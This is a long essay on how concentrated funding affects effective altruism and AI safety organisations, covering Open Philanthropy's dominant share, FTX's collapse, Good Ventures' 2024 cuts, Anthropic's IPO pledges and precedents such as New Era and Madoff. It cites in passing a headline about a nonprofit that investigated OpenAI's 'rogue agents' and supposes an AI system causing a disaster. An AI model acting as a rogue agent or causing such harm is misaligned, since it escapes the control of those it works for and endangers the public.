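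Diversifying in the short term is nearly impossible for most mid-sized and large organisations because most of the movement's money comes from one funder. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $691 million, while the movement's other recorded donors and funds, excluding GiveWell, gave roughly $87 million. Open Philanthropy therefore provided 89% of this money, and the average organisation, weighted by budget, had to rely on it for about that share of its funding unless it could raise money outside the movement.

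A small charity can depend on the main donor less than this average, but only by using up other donors' money. Suppose a field spends $100 million a year, $89 million of it from one donor. If the other donors fully fund 20 charities with budgets of $500,000 each, they have only $1 million left for the rest of the field, which then depends on the main donor for 99% of its funding.

An organisation that gets half its money from one donor could also end its dependence by halving its budget, but it would then do less work every year to avoid a loss that might never come. Raising outside money is better where possible, and it is easier for global health than for insect welfare. But fundraising itself costs money, and as a commenter on the EA Forum pointed out, a charity that gets $200,000 to do $200,000 worth of work has nothing left for it.

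Research on other nonprofits gives diversification only modest support. Hung and Hager's 2019 meta-analysis combined 258 results from 40 studies and found that nonprofits with more diverse revenue were slightly healthier financially. It is unclear which causes which, since a healthy charity may find it easier to attract new kinds of income. The studies also mostly compare types of revenue, such as donations, government grants and fees, so they don't directly test the risk of relying on a single donor.

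Foster and Fine, in *How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (2007), reported that of more than 200,000 American nonprofits founded since 1970, only 144 had reached $50 million in annual revenue. Most of these had grown by raising the bulk of their money from one type of funder and building an organisation to suit it. This seems to favour relying on one type of funder, but not on one donor, since a single type can include thousands of donors. A charity funded entirely by small gifts is safe from the bankruptcy of any one giver. The study also sampled only organisations that had succeeded, so it leaves out any that relied on one type of funder and closed when those funders lost interest.

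### More small donors

One advantage of small donors is that they rarely all stop giving at once. Lewars argued that recruiting them also occasionally brings in a very rich donor, and that their gifts let large donors support riskier or less popular work. He was dismayed that people earning to give had felt unwelcome at the movement's London conference in 2021. At least one prominent forum user later regretted discouraging others from earning to give.

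Spreading the funding is difficult because of the amounts involved. If 1,000 people earned to give and donated an average of $50,000 a year, they would provide $50 million, about an eighth of what Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave to AI safety and related work in 2025. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which was open to the general public, received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors that year, and Longview is now closing it.

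Small gifts may also change less than their donors expect. A commenter on Murphy's proposal described what philosophers and economists call the hidden zero problem. Suppose a charity wants $10 million and a foundation always covers whatever is missing. If small donors increase their giving from $8 million to $9 million, the foundation reduces its grant from $2 million to $1 million, and the charity's budget stays the same. The extra million only saves the foundation money, which is useful if the foundation spends it well elsewhere. Small donors help the charity more as insurance, because their $9 million would still be there if the foundation failed.

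### Reserves and money paid in advance

Reserves and advance payments protect against both a sudden stop in funding and contagion. A three-year grant paid in yearly instalments gives much less protection than the same grant paid in full at the start. ProPublica, for example, received only one of its three FTX instalments. But a donor who pays in full at the start can't stop funding a project that goes badly, and advance payment doesn't protect against clawbacks.

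Individuals can hold reserves too. High salaries make organisations more expensive to rescue, but they let staff save for a period without work. The pay cuts Habryka considered in 2023 would therefore have moved some of the risk from organisations to their employees.

Murphy mentioned endowments, or permanent reserves, for whole causes, which would also protect grantees if a donor changed its mind. But at a return of 4%, an endowment needs $25 million to pay out $1 million a year, and most donors would rather spend much of that money on the problem now.

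### More grantmakers with the same donors

Several new grantmakers have started since 2023. Manifund, an open platform where independent regrantors can fund projects within days, began that year. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also began in 2023 and has raised more than $30 million and made over 150 grants. Leading AI developers and several foundations set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. In 2026 Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, in which a panel of evaluators advises several donors at once.

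Having more grantmakers gives applicants more chances to find someone who understands their work. It diversifies judgement, as the Future Fund's regrantors did, but it diversifies the money only if the grantmakers have different donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), an older grantmaker, recommended $63.13 million in its main 2026 round, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Jaan Tallinn is paying $34.10 million of this and Moskovitz $29.03 million. Both are also funding the first round of Lightcone Commons.

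Suppose a charity gets half its budget from Coefficient and half from SFF, and Moskovitz pays 46% of its SFF grant, as he does of the whole round. About 73% of its budget then comes from him or from the foundation he shares with Tuna, and its effective number of funders is 1.7 rather than 2. If the couple stopped giving, the charity would lose that 73%, including nearly half of the SFF grant it had counted as diversification.

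Donors can also limit a grantmaker's independence. SFF used twelve part-time recommenders in 2026, but some applications they wanted to fund did not go forward. In October, one recipient's public statements led SFF to withdraw a recommendation it had already announced, and SFF's funders declined to pay the rest of the grant.

The reverse arrangement, in which many donors rely on one grantmaker, diversifies the money but leaves the same people choosing the grants. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has moved in this direction. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) described a major change of course as Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, neared the level of spending its founders wanted. Coefficient now looks for other donors who give more than $250,000 a year.

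The Long-Term Future Fund tried to depend less on Open Philanthropy, which had provided about 45% of its money in 2022. Bergal and colleagues reported that, to ease the change, Open Philanthropy offered in 2023 to add two dollars for each dollar from small donors over six months, up to a total of $3.5 million. This gave small donors a strong reason to contribute, though two-thirds of the combined money still came from Open Philanthropy.

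The fund then shrank. It had recommended $13 million in grants in the 16 months to April 2023, but Manifund puts its giving for all of 2025 at $1.2 million. In August 2026 the fund announced that it was closing and would spend its last $2.8 million or so mainly through Lightcone Commons. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects to give about $4 million this year. The original fund had lost its main donor and did not find another of similar size, but this may not explain the whole decline, since its chair was also leaving in 2023 and it needed new managers.

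### Checks on donors

Checks on donors address the risks of shared judgement and reputation, and sometimes of legal exposure. *My updates after FTX* argues that people should not assume effective altruists are more trustworthy than average, because although most of them probably are, a minority is not and is hard to identify. In Devex's *What will FTX’s collapse mean for global health and development*, experts said that even nonprofits which had never taken FTX money would probably become more careful about whose money they accepted.

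Lewars suggested that donors give through registered charitable foundations and that the movement stop idolizing single donors. He thought giving through a foundation might have spared FTX's grantees from clawbacks. That now looks too hopeful, because the court in the Goodly Labs case let the estate pursue grants made through the FTX Foundation. Breaking up Effective Ventures addressed a different legal risk, that one project could be liable for another's debts.

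Some funders now have stricter rules about whose money they take. The Astralis Foundation pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses money from major AI companies, their employees, governments and political parties active in AI policy. In October 2026 Coefficient said that it and Good Ventures would by default give all their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation. This removes a financial interest that might bias their policy grants, but it also gives the charity some exposure to AI share prices, which it will have to manage.

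### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of smaller causes and, by default, enter no new ones in the near term. The causes it was dropping made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures said it had expanded too fast for its leaders to engage properly with each cause, and that the decision was its own, not Open Philanthropy's. It expected to leave good opportunities unfunded and hoped other donors would fund them.

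Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the news on the EA Forum in *An update from Good Ventures*. He apologised to the affected grantees and called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially in work on catastrophic risks. Neither organisation published a list of the causes, but Forum users pieced together one that included wild animals, farmed shrimp and insects, and research on whether digital minds might deserve moral concern. Habryka said that Lightcone and other parts of the rationalist community, which overlaps with effective altruism, had also lost access to the money.

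These fields had little in common except their donor. A researcher on insect pain and an AI safety forum could both have been doing excellent work and still have lost their funding in the same month because Good Ventures changed its mind. This was a correlated failure, even though there was no fraud or market crash and Good Ventures was entitled to change its mind.

A cut that is minor for a donor can be most of a grantee's income. If Open Philanthropy had given 5% less in 2023, its share of the movement's recorded funding would have fallen only from 89% to 88%. But the Shrimp Welfare Project was getting 80–90% of its money from Open Philanthropy, as one of its staff wrote in reply to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*.

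Moskovitz answered critics at length on the forum, writing that money was not his scarcest resource. Each cause also used up energy, attention and political influence, and he felt responsible for what his grants supported. He wasn't convinced, for example, that insect welfare was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs, and would rather someone who felt strongly about it took over. He had deferred to others' judgement for a long time, until it became too much.

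Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy had itself helped concentrate the funding by discouraging him from working on SFF and on Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to draw in more donors. Another commenter doubted that Open Philanthropy's money would have diversified the funding, since Tallinn was already an independent donor to both. Habryka explained that he had wanted the money to pay for building and running the programme, not for the grants.

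Moskovitz said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had dissuaded Habryka, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. He wrote that when FTX appeared, "it felt like plurality was happening". A commenter said it had been a mistake to think that two large funders were enough. Moskovitz replied that he had never thought two were enough, but had seen FTX as momentum, and that "'Tomorrow, there will be more of us' doesn't feel true anymore."

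They also disagreed about what attracts other rich donors. Habryka thought that unusual research, on subjects such as wild animal suffering and decision theory, had helped attract Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, and that cutting it would make the movement more dependent on Moskovitz. Moskovitz thought the movement was becoming less appealing to other funders, and connected this with the causes he was now leaving. Each could be right about different donors, but the movement would still have to decide which kind to recruit.

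One commenter proposed that Good Ventures give a large sum to an independent endowment, which could then fund unpopular work without involving Moskovitz. Moskovitz had once suggested this too, but his team told him that critics would still blame him. People in San Francisco, for example, associated him with a controversial district attorney he hadn't voted for, because of a 2019 grant to a group that later supported the attorney. Habryka agreed that an endowment would not protect Moskovitz's reputation, but argued that it would still create a new, independent funder. Moskovitz left the idea open for a later year, in case a real plurality of funders proved impossible.

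More donors would not necessarily protect the movement's reputation either. A commenter pointed out that with many funders, none can stop another from backing something that embarrasses everyone. A second foundation, FTX, had not protected Moskovitz's reputation, since outsiders came to see him as a follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview.

Grantees coped better than they had in 2022, partly because they had more notice. The Shrimp Welfare Project's existing grant ran until the end of 2025, about 18 months after the announcement. McCaleb's foundation, the Navigation Fund, then agreed to fill the gap through 2026, and made commitments through the same year to Wild Animal Initiative and to Rethink Priorities' work on insects. This rescued all three organisations but replaced one shared donor with another, whose commitments to them all ended at the same time. The Arthropoda Foundation, which supports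 scientists studying insect welfare, had replaced only part of the lost money when it replied, and Rethink Priorities had no long-term commitments for its work on digital minds.

In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed its decision. It became willing to fund work on digital minds again, and to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas case by case. Any researchers who had left the field in the meantime would have had to be persuaded to return.

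### Coefficient Giving's share in 2026

The most recent figures on who funds AI safety come from Manifund, which last updated them on 1 November 2026. Many are estimates, and most of the 2026 figures are for planned funding.

| Grantmaker | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
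| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M |
| Five smaller grantmakers | $17M | $53M |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |

Coefficient's share therefore seems to be falling while its giving more than doubles. The 54% figure could be too high or too low. Coefficient's billion covers all catastrophic risks, and if 30% of it went to pandemics and other causes, its share of AI safety funding would be about 45%. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it said it was finalising in June, and without the foundation's $250 million, Coefficient's share would be 62%. Plans also change quickly. A summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* had forecast $350 million from Longview and only $20 million from Lightcone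 Commons.

Taken at face value, the table gives an effective number of grantmakers of 1.8 in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026. If Moskovitz's payments through SFF and Lightcone Commons are counted with Coefficient's, the 2026 figure falls to about 2.9, slightly above the 2.7 estimated for the whole movement before FTX fell. Like that earlier figure, it probably overstates the protection against correlated failure, because the next large donors' wealth is mainly in shares of AI companies, as TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* notes.

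## Dependence on Anthropic shares compared with dependence on FTX

Much of the new money that effective altruists expect would come from people at Anthropic, the AI developer that makes the Claude models. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record.

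FTX, an early backer of Anthropic, invested about $500 million in 2022, and its bankrupt estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Anthropic was worth around $20 billion that year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, so the stake was perhaps 6.5% of the company. Even if later share issues had diluted it to 2%, it would have been worth $30 billion at the IPO price. That is nearly three times the trial judge's figure for the losses of FTX's customers, investors and lenders.

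The FTX estate was probably still right to sell its Anthropic shares, because its creditors were waiting for their money and keeping it in one private company would have been a gamble on their behalf. A charity that receives Anthropic shares has a similar choice. It may regret selling them if their value rises, but it can't pay salaries with them.

### What Anthropic and its staff have promised

The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. The pledges are voluntary and the founders can withdraw them, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimates that the same pledges were worth about $38 billion in early 2026, when investors valued the company at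 $380 billion.

About half of Anthropic's employees pledge shares to charities of their choice, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees give, and one for each that newer employees give. It has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimated that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the match could add about $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

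The company is also putting 5% of its shares, nearly 850 million, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50%. UA.News puts the next threshold at $124.50 a share.

The IPO price was $83, and the shares reached $115.10 on their first day before closing at $97.17. They then fell to $73.85 on 25 November and recovered to a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. The table applies these prices to the promised shares. The founders' figure uses the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, minus the shares they sold at the listing. The employees' figure is inferred from TechCrunch's estimate.

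| | Shares | At $83 (IPO) | At $73.85 (25 November) | At $122.18 (3 December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledges | about 1,350M | $112B | $100B | $165B |
| Public Benefit Fund | 850M | $71B | $63B | $104B |
| Employees' pledges | about 240M | $20B | $18B | $29B |
| Company match | 550M | $46B | $41B | $67B |
| Total | about 2,990M | $248B | $221B | $365B |

(Rounding means that some columns do not add up exactly.)

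The total rose by about $144 billion in eight days. Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, has directed a little more than $8 billion since 2014.

### Pledged, donated and spendable money

Charities can spend very little of this money today, since most of it has only been pledged. Many employees will give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. After contributing shares, donors can't take them back, even if they lose their jobs or lose interest in giving. But other charities can't spend the money until the shares have been sold and a grant has been made, which may take a long time. Until the sale, the shares can still lose value.

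The Public Benefit Fund is harder to classify because Anthropic has committed the shares but wholly owns the fund, so no independent charity has received them. The first commitment the fund has announced is $200 million to study AI's effect on workers, less than 0.3% of the fund's value at the IPO price.

A lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a fixed period after an IPO, delays most of the rest. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, they must set the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days. KSL reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring. The co-founders cannot sell most of theirs for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to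 7% as insider selling fears grow*, so the largest pledge may pay out little before November 2027.

The sales could also lower the share price. Only about 6% of the company's shares trade freely, and the promised shares amount to three times the 980 million sold in the IPO. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, up to 3 billion insider shares could become eligible for sale on a single day, by mid-May 2027 at the latest. If many donors sold in the same few weeks, each would reduce what the others could give, much as failing banks in Haldane and May's account push down the price of assets that other banks hold. Spreading the sales over several years would reduce this effect, but donors would be exposed to a crash for longer.

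### A 60% fall

A fall of 60% would not be extraordinary for a technology company. Meta's shares lost roughly three-quarters of their value from the start of 2022 to early November, and Anthropic's fell 36% from their first-day high in less than a week.

Suppose a charity gets $2 million a year from its usual donors. In December 2026, when Anthropic shares are priced at $120, a few long-serving employees promise to give the charity 6,250 shares at the end of May. The company's match will add 18,750, making the gift worth $3 million at that price. The charity sets a budget of $5 million for 2027 and starts hiring in January. By the end of May, it has spent about $2.1 million, more than its usual donors give in a year.

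The share price then falls to $48, which reduces the gift's value to $1.2 million. The charity has $1.1 million left for the remaining seven months, which it had expected to cost $2.9 million. It has to cut monthly spending by about 62%, even though the shares were to provide only 60% of its budget and kept some of their value. The cut is so deep because the charity spent at the full rate for five months.

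Donors who have just lost more than half their wealth may also withdraw their pledges. The charity would then lose the company's match too, so with a three-to-one match it would lose four shares for each one an employee keeps. If donors who had pledged a third of the shares withdraw, the cut becomes 75%.

If the charity had kept its budget at $2 million until the gift arrived, it would have lost no staff in the crash and would have had $1.2 million to expand with. The drawback of waiting is five months of slower growth if the shares hold their value. Waiting seems worthwhile for most charities, though a project that could prevent serious harm in those five months might reasonably risk expanding before the gift arrives.

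Other charities would be cutting their budgets at the same time and applying to the same remaining funders. Some of those funders have already begun to spend more because they expect more funding to arrive. In July, Coefficient increased its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion and cited "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Alexander Berger, its chief executive, said it wanted to spend faster partly because of such trends. Spending faster makes sense if the Anthropic money arrives, but otherwise Coefficient will have less left to help charities that lose funding. Its main donors were also early investors in Anthropic, although a spokesperson told The New York Times that they had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025.

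AI safety charities may have a partial hedge that malaria charities lack. If Anthropic's shares crash because AI turns out to be less capable than investors hoped, making AI safe may be less urgent, so losing some of the money would matter less. But the price could also fall because cheaper rivals take Anthropic's customers, or because an AI system causes a disaster and governments restrict the industry. In either case, AI safety would need as much money as before, and probably more after a disaster.

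### Where the comparison with FTX breaks down

FTX's money disappeared because customers' deposits were missing. Anthropic sells a product, and anyone can now read its accounts. In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $693 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at about $131 billion at the end of June.

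FTX had also passed an audit, so audited accounts offer only limited reassurance. Listed companies have to keep publishing their results, and this offers better protection because many investors can make money by finding flaws in them. A hidden fraud on the scale of FTX's therefore seems much less likely at Anthropic. A large fall in its share price is still quite possible, because five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue and it has some $900 billion of commitments for computing power and data centres.

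The legal risk is also smaller. Jeff Kaufman, who wrote about professional investors after FTX failed, told Transformer that donations from legitimately earned shares would not face clawbacks like those against the Future Fund's grantees, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. That seems right for nearly all donors. If an employee went bankrupt, a charity might face a claim over that employee's recent gifts, but one person's bankruptcy would not affect hundreds of grantees at once.

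The Future Fund had one funder, whereas Anthropic has about 5,300 employees who may each choose different charities. Anthropic's seven founders hold almost equal stakes, so they count as seven funders if only the size of their stakes is considered. But the amount each can give depends on the same share price. If the correlation between those amounts is 0.9, the seven founders are equivalent to about 1.1 independent donors. Having many donors therefore protects charities well when one donor changes its mind, as Good Ventures did in 2024, but it hardly helps if the share price crashes.

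A crash in Anthropic's share price would probably still leave grantees some funding, because they have two protections that FTX's grantees lacked. Donors would still have 40% of their wealth after a 60% fall, and shares already in charitable accounts would stay there whatever happened to the donors.

### Donors from the industry that grantees study

Bankman-Fried's fortune came from cryptocurrency, which few of his grantees studied. Anthropic's staff may become major donors to the people who assess whether Anthropic's models are dangerous. *ea as a moloch nobody chose* describes how effective altruists made AI safety a priority, some of them joined AI companies that made them rich, and their money now goes back to organisations including those that evaluate the companies.

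Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that independent bodies review AI developers' safety claims, and it requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, once headed Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He acknowledged the difficulty, writing that many employees have social ties to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviews. A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on a high share price for its funding.

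A conflict of interest can arise without anyone asking for a favour. Suppose an evaluator gets half its budget from Anthropic employees and finds that a new Anthropic model should not be released. Publishing the finding could lower the value of its next grant and embarrass the friends who provide it. Many evaluators would publish anyway, but outsiders might trust them less, particularly when they find nothing wrong.

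A slower and safer approach to AI could also cost the movement money. Anthropic has warned investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and lower the value of its shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Holding back a dangerous model would be a success for AI safety, but the field might lose part of its funding. Donors have some say in such decisions because employees get special votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Mowshowitz writes that the employees and the founders together can overrule the trust that elects most of the company's directors.

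Critics of the industry suspect that the money already has an influence. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A refusal is weak evidence of this, since a funder may think a campaign is ineffective. Transformer, which reported the accusation, disclosed that Coefficient is its own main funder. Many organisations in the field share funders, so journalists who cover these conflicts of interest may have to declare their own.

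The most practical suggestions come from a commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, who was worried less about direct pressure than about people quietly avoiding certain opinions. Organisations could publish how much of their money comes from people with a large stake in AI companies and set a limit on it. Those doing the most sensitive work could refuse major gifts from such donors or get longer-term funding with some independent protection against non-renewal. Other donors could fund work that might upset AI insiders. A limit would also reduce the financial risk. A charity that gets at most 20% of its budget from Anthropic shares would lose at most 12% of its budget if the shares fell by 60%. But if every AI safety group adopted a low limit, much of these donors' money might have to go elsewhere.

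Anthropic presents the Public Benefit Fund as a way to pursue its mission more flexibly and on a larger scale. The fund might donate to nonprofits or directly to specific groups of people. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, the company has said that none of the fund's equity will pay for lobbying or political giving. It has promised details of the fund's governance in the coming months. The fund's rules do not cover what employees do with their own money.

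### Planning for the money before it arrives

In December 2025, Kaufman argued for giving sooner in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*. He usually gives away half of his income and was considering giving some of his savings as well. He argued that if billions were coming, the projects he cared about would soon be limited by staff and experience, which take time to build, rather than by money. A donation that helped a project prepare was therefore worth more than the same donation later. At the time, a prediction market put the most likely IPO date around June 2027, and the valuation under discussion was $300 billion. Anthropic went public seven months before that date, at five times that valuation.

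Kaufman's argument resembles MacAskill's 2022 argument that the movement should prepare above all for having more money, but Kaufman proposed to pay for the preparation with money he already had. A project funded this way would be safe as long as it did not take on permanent costs that only Anthropic's donors could cover.

Expectations have grown since then. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the success of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy, and *philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* puts the figure at around $50 billion. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has secured investment to supply mobile phones to many more recipients who need them, which should be useful even if the boom is smaller than expected. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, expects considerable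 new support for animal causes, especially from mid-sized donors, and thinks effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

Some employees of leading AI companies get up to 20 unsolicited emails a week from charities and wealth managers, according to *how not to fundraise from anthropic staff*. Effective altruism and Anthropic also have close social ties. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from four of its main rivals combined. Dario and Daniela Amodei have distanced themselves from the movement, but Dario has signed the Giving What We Can pledge.

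The writer jenn, in *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, worries about what abundant money does to a community that runs on trust. Members had only begun to discuss this in spring 2022, and FTX's collapse ended the discussion before they settled anything. Abraham Rowe (2026) raises similar worries in *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*. About six months before FTX fell, he drafted a post about the US congressional campaign of Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist. He thought the campaign was badly thought out and could ruin the movement's reputation, but he never published the post. In May 2026 he wrote that some of the same feelings had returned, and recalled that money had also lowered the community's standards during the FTX period.

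Rowe calls Anthropic a legitimate company and does not suspect a fraud like FTX's. He expects that its money will probably do good, but he worries about the effect on people's choices. While he was leaving his job to start a charity with a narrow purpose, he had offers of much better-paid jobs with no clear benefit to the world, and he felt daily pressure to move to San Francisco to be near the people with influence. He also saw many people he knew putting more effort into influencing Anthropic's staff than into working out how to do good.

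One commenter replied to Rowe that people may disagree with him about which work matters most, and that he should argue about particular projects instead of a general mood. Another pointed out that many well-qualified effective altruists still can't find jobs in the field, so the easy money Rowe described reaches only some of them. A third doubted that money had corrupted many of the people who moved from AI safety to building more capable models, because the ones he knew had never shared the movement's worries. Someone else answered that thoughtful people whom money had corrupted would also have reasons that are hard to dismiss, so from outside they would look much the same as people it hadn't corrupted.

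## What the case shows about concentrating careers on AI risk

FTX's collapse also led to an argument about which problems effective altruists should work on. People who had known Bankman-Fried for years misjudged him, and some of them had helped persuade others to work on the long-term future and AI. If the community could be so wrong about a donor, it may also be making a mistake by directing so many careers toward one problem.

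The argument has four steps:

1. Members of the movement share funders, advisers and sources of information.
2. FTX showed that a failure in one of these can reach many members at once.
3. A mistaken view of how much AI risk matters would spread in the same way.
4. The community should therefore spread its careers over more problems.

*How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) draws a similar lesson and calls for a humbler, more decentralised movement. Its author had said on a podcast in May 2022, six months before the collapse, that effective altruism had "a great hunger for and blindness to power". This criticism is about who makes decisions rather than which cause is best, but if more people made the decisions, members would probably end up in more varied careers.

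Few people dispute that members share major sources of funding and career advice. Coefficient Giving supplied most of the recorded AI safety grants in 2025, and 80,000 Hours, which had once presented Bankman-Fried as an example to follow, advises many members on their careers.

The FTX collapse also showed that harm can spread through these shared ties, though it spread much further through some than others. Much of the longtermist funding stopped within days, while members' satisfaction with the community fell only moderately and very few of those surveyed had stopped donating. A failure that does great harm through shared funding may therefore do less through shared opinions.

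### New Era, 1995

Before FTX, close-knit charitable communities had already lost money to people they trusted. In 1989 John G. Bennett Jr., a Philadelphia businessman, began asking donors to leave their gifts with his Foundation for New Era Philanthropy for a few months before the money went to charity. He told them wealthy anonymous donors would double the money.

No such donors existed. According to the ruling on Bennett's appeal, *United States of America v. John G. Bennett, Jr* (Scirica, 1998), he paid earlier participants with later participants' money, which made New Era a Ponzi scheme. He later let charities deposit their own funds too. By the time New Era went bankrupt in May 1995, it had taken in about $354 million, and its victims were about $135 million short.

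Bennett was an evangelical Christian, and more than 180 evangelical groups took part in New Era. Smith (2020), in *25 Years Ago*, calls it a classic affinity fraud because the victims knew Bennett or were one or two acquaintances away from him. William Simon, a former US Treasury secretary, praised Bennett to others and lost $3 million himself, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *New Era Founder Took Comfort-and Cash-From Former Treasury Secretary* (1998).

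Albert Meyer, who taught accounting at a small Christian college in Michigan and worked in its business office, noticed that the college had sent Bennett $296,000. New Era said it paid its expenses from the interest on deposits, but Meyer calculated that ninety days' interest on the college's money would be less than $4,000. He warned his managers, the college's chairman, the tax authority and the securities regulator, but the scheme continued. When the college's first deposit came back doubled, a colleague waved the cheque in his face. Meyer kept his doubts, unlike many of Alameda's early critics, who gave theirs up when FTX's success seemed to prove them wrong.

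New Era also shows a limit of routine checks on donors. When people asked Bennett about his board, he said it was made up of prominent people, but there was no board. He gave the tax authority invented minutes of its meetings, and New Era received a favourable audit letter. A charity that asks whether a donor's company has a functioning board should also phone one of the supposed members.

The charities recovered most of their money, much of it from one another. Christianity Today's *New Era Settlement Seeks $85 Million in Repayments* reports that $85 million had ended up with nonprofits that got more out of New Era than they put in. Princeton University, for example, had deposited nothing and received more than $2.2 million in grants. A coalition of 185 Christian organisations urged such groups to repay voluntarily, but most waited to see what the others would do. A settlement then required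 them to return at least 65%, about $39 million in total (Education Week, 1996). New Era's broker, Prudential Securities, agreed to pay another $18 million, after which the head of an evangelical accreditation body projected a recovery of 85–90% (Christianity Today, *New Era*).

That projection seems about right. At Bennett's sentencing in September 1997, the judge said the loss was down to about $20 million, which is 15% of $135 million. Meyer thinks the recovery was far below 90%, and Smith writes that victims never got about $135 million back, but $135 million looks like the loss at the time of the bankruptcy. *Four Lawsuits Over Charity Fraud Settled*, in the Los Angeles Times, puts the victims' claims at more than $500 million. New Era never took in that much, so the victims were presumably counting the doubling Bennett had promised.

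Some charities suffered badly while they waited. Chapel Ministries in Illinois sold its two office buildings and laid off eight of its 40 workers.

FTX's grantees were worse off in one respect. The money that New Era's winners returned went to other charities, many of them in the same community, whereas the $26.8 million that Effective Ventures returned went to FTX's creditors and left the movement as a whole poorer.

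### Madoff, 2008

Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme was far larger, and many Jewish charities and foundations had invested their endowments with him. Some closed within days of his arrest on 11 December 2008. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A year after Madoff's arrest, charities still picking up pieces* (2009) names three foundations that lost everything: Picower ($1 billion), Levy ($240 million) and Chais ($198 million).

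The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In Scandal's Wake* cites an estimate that Jewish foundations and charities lost $2.5 billion, though some of that was probably profit that existed only on Madoff's statements. A research institute counted 90 foundations that had at least some of their money with him in 2007.

Institutions with other assets mostly survived. Yeshiva University, where Madoff was treasurer, said it lost $110 million of its $1.3 billion endowment, or about 8%. Hadassah, a women's Zionist organisation, lost as much as $90 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that the surviving institutions spent the next year cutting staff and grants, often hoping for new donors who never came. Some also faced demands to return money they had withdrawn earlier, because their supposed profits had come from other investors.

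The JEHT Foundation most closely resembled the Future Fund. It gave away $20 million to $30 million a year until Madoff's fraud forced it to close. The Juvenile Law Center in Philadelphia had used a $250,000 JEHT grant partly for legal action and did not know who would pay for the rest of the work, according to The Forward's *Madoff Scandal Rips Apart Close World of Jewish Philanthropy*. Like the Future Fund's grantees, it was harmed by its funder's collapse. JEHT's 24 employees lost their jobs. The Ford Foundation and other funders contacted some of the grantees, but JEHT's president, Robert Crane, thought these funders were unlikely to cover the whole loss, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Three Foundations Close After Losing Money in Alleged Ponzi Scheme*.

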